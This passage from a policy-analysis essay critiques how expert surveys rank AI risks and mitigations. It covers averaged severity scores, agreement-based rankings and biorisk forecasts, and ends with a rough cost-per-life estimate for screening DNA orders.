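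Asking for a whole distribution is a good way to avoid stacking and hidden caution. But the main ranking uses the average level on a scale from 1 to 5, which treats each step as equal. The study's financial bands for levels 3 to 5 are $1 million to $100 million, $100 million to $10 billion, and $100 billion or more. A risk that is certain to cost $1 billion (level 4) has the same average level as one with equal chances of costing $10 million (level 3) and $1 trillion (level 5), although the expected cost of the second is 500 times as high. Averaging levels is much like taking a geometric mean of the costs, so it gives little weight to rare disasters.

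The top five risks on this measure are almost tied, with scores from 3.44 to 3.49. Their chances of catastrophe vary more, from 12.8 percent for false information to 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities (abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm). Competitive dynamics (pressure to release unsafe systems in a race) ties for first on average severity but ranks below power centralisation on the chance of catastrophe.

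The second scenario looks more useful for choosing mitigations. These are the mean chances of catastrophe for the four risks where Saeri and colleagues report both figures most clearly:

| Risk | Without new mitigations | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 45% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% | about 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | about 40% |
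| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 60% |

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both fell by about 10 percentage points, the largest falls in the study. Saeri and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect headroom, since a risk that starts higher has further to fall. If mitigations halved every risk, the largest would lose the most points without being any easier to reduce. Experts may also think these risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them is already under way, and the study's data can't distinguish between the three explanations. Measuring each fall relative to the risk's starting level largely removes the headroom effect, and competitive dynamics then looks the most responsive of the four risks. But the experts had only a brief description of the mitigations and may have imagined quite different policies, so the falls can't be attributed to a particular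 measure.

The estimates may also be more cautious for some risks than for others. Experts rated only their own areas, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163, and specialists may worry more than others about the risk they study. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it had ranked 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which mitigations work or what they cost, so a developer would need to add that information to the study's ranking of hazards before ranking mitigations.

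*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four types of risk. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information did best overall, with 70 to 91 percent agreement depending on the risk. The ranking varied with the type of risk. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs came fourth for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but 15th for harm to democratic processes.

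A measure that most experts agree works may prevent less harm than one they disagree about. Suppose 90 percent of experts think one measure prevents 5 percent of the harm and the rest think it does nothing, while 60 percent think another prevents half and the rest think it does nothing. Averaged over the experts, the first measure prevents 4.5 percent of the harm and the second 30 percent, but a survey of agreement would rank the first well above the second. Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts they surveyed to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well under competent regulators. This assumption makes every measure look better, probably most of all those that are hardest to enforce. The results are therefore more useful for listing candidate measures than for dividing a budget among them.

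Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of the effect for one hazard. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, they asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about mitigations and how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028.

| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
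|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The condition in the second row had already been met when the study appeared. Most participants had expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists in April 2025. The mitigations in the last row remove 0.85 percentage points, or about two thirds of the risk in that scenario. They include protection against users who try to trick a model into answering, a ban on releasing the most advanced models as open weights, and checks on customers and their orders. The combined figure doesn't show how much each one contributes, so it can't be used to rank them.

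It also depends on the pessimistic premise that half of non-experts can make influenza. That is far from the evidence of mid-2025, since few novices with AI help completed even the easier tasks of the laboratory trial. If the analyst gives this scenario a 10 percent chance, it contributes 0.085 points to the expected benefit, and she must add any benefit the mitigations would have in less extreme scenarios.

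These figures need adjusting before they can be compared with the Delphi study's. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for a single year and counts only epidemics. Saeri and colleagues report means for five years and include financial losses and many kinds of harm. Part of the gap between 1.5 percent and 21.5 percent comes from these differences.

The forecasts can still help with a decision about cost. In the extreme scenario, a cut of 0.85 points would save at least 850 lives a year on average, if one treats the medians as means. If that scenario has a 10 percent chance of happening, the figure falls to 85. If companies handled 10 million gene-length orders a year (an invented number), checking the customers at £0.95 each would cost £9.5 million, or about £110,000 per life saved. That seems a good price, but it leaves out the cost of the AI safeguards and the ban on open-weight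 models. The ban could cost far more than the screening, so a developer or government would need to know how much of the benefit depends on the ban.
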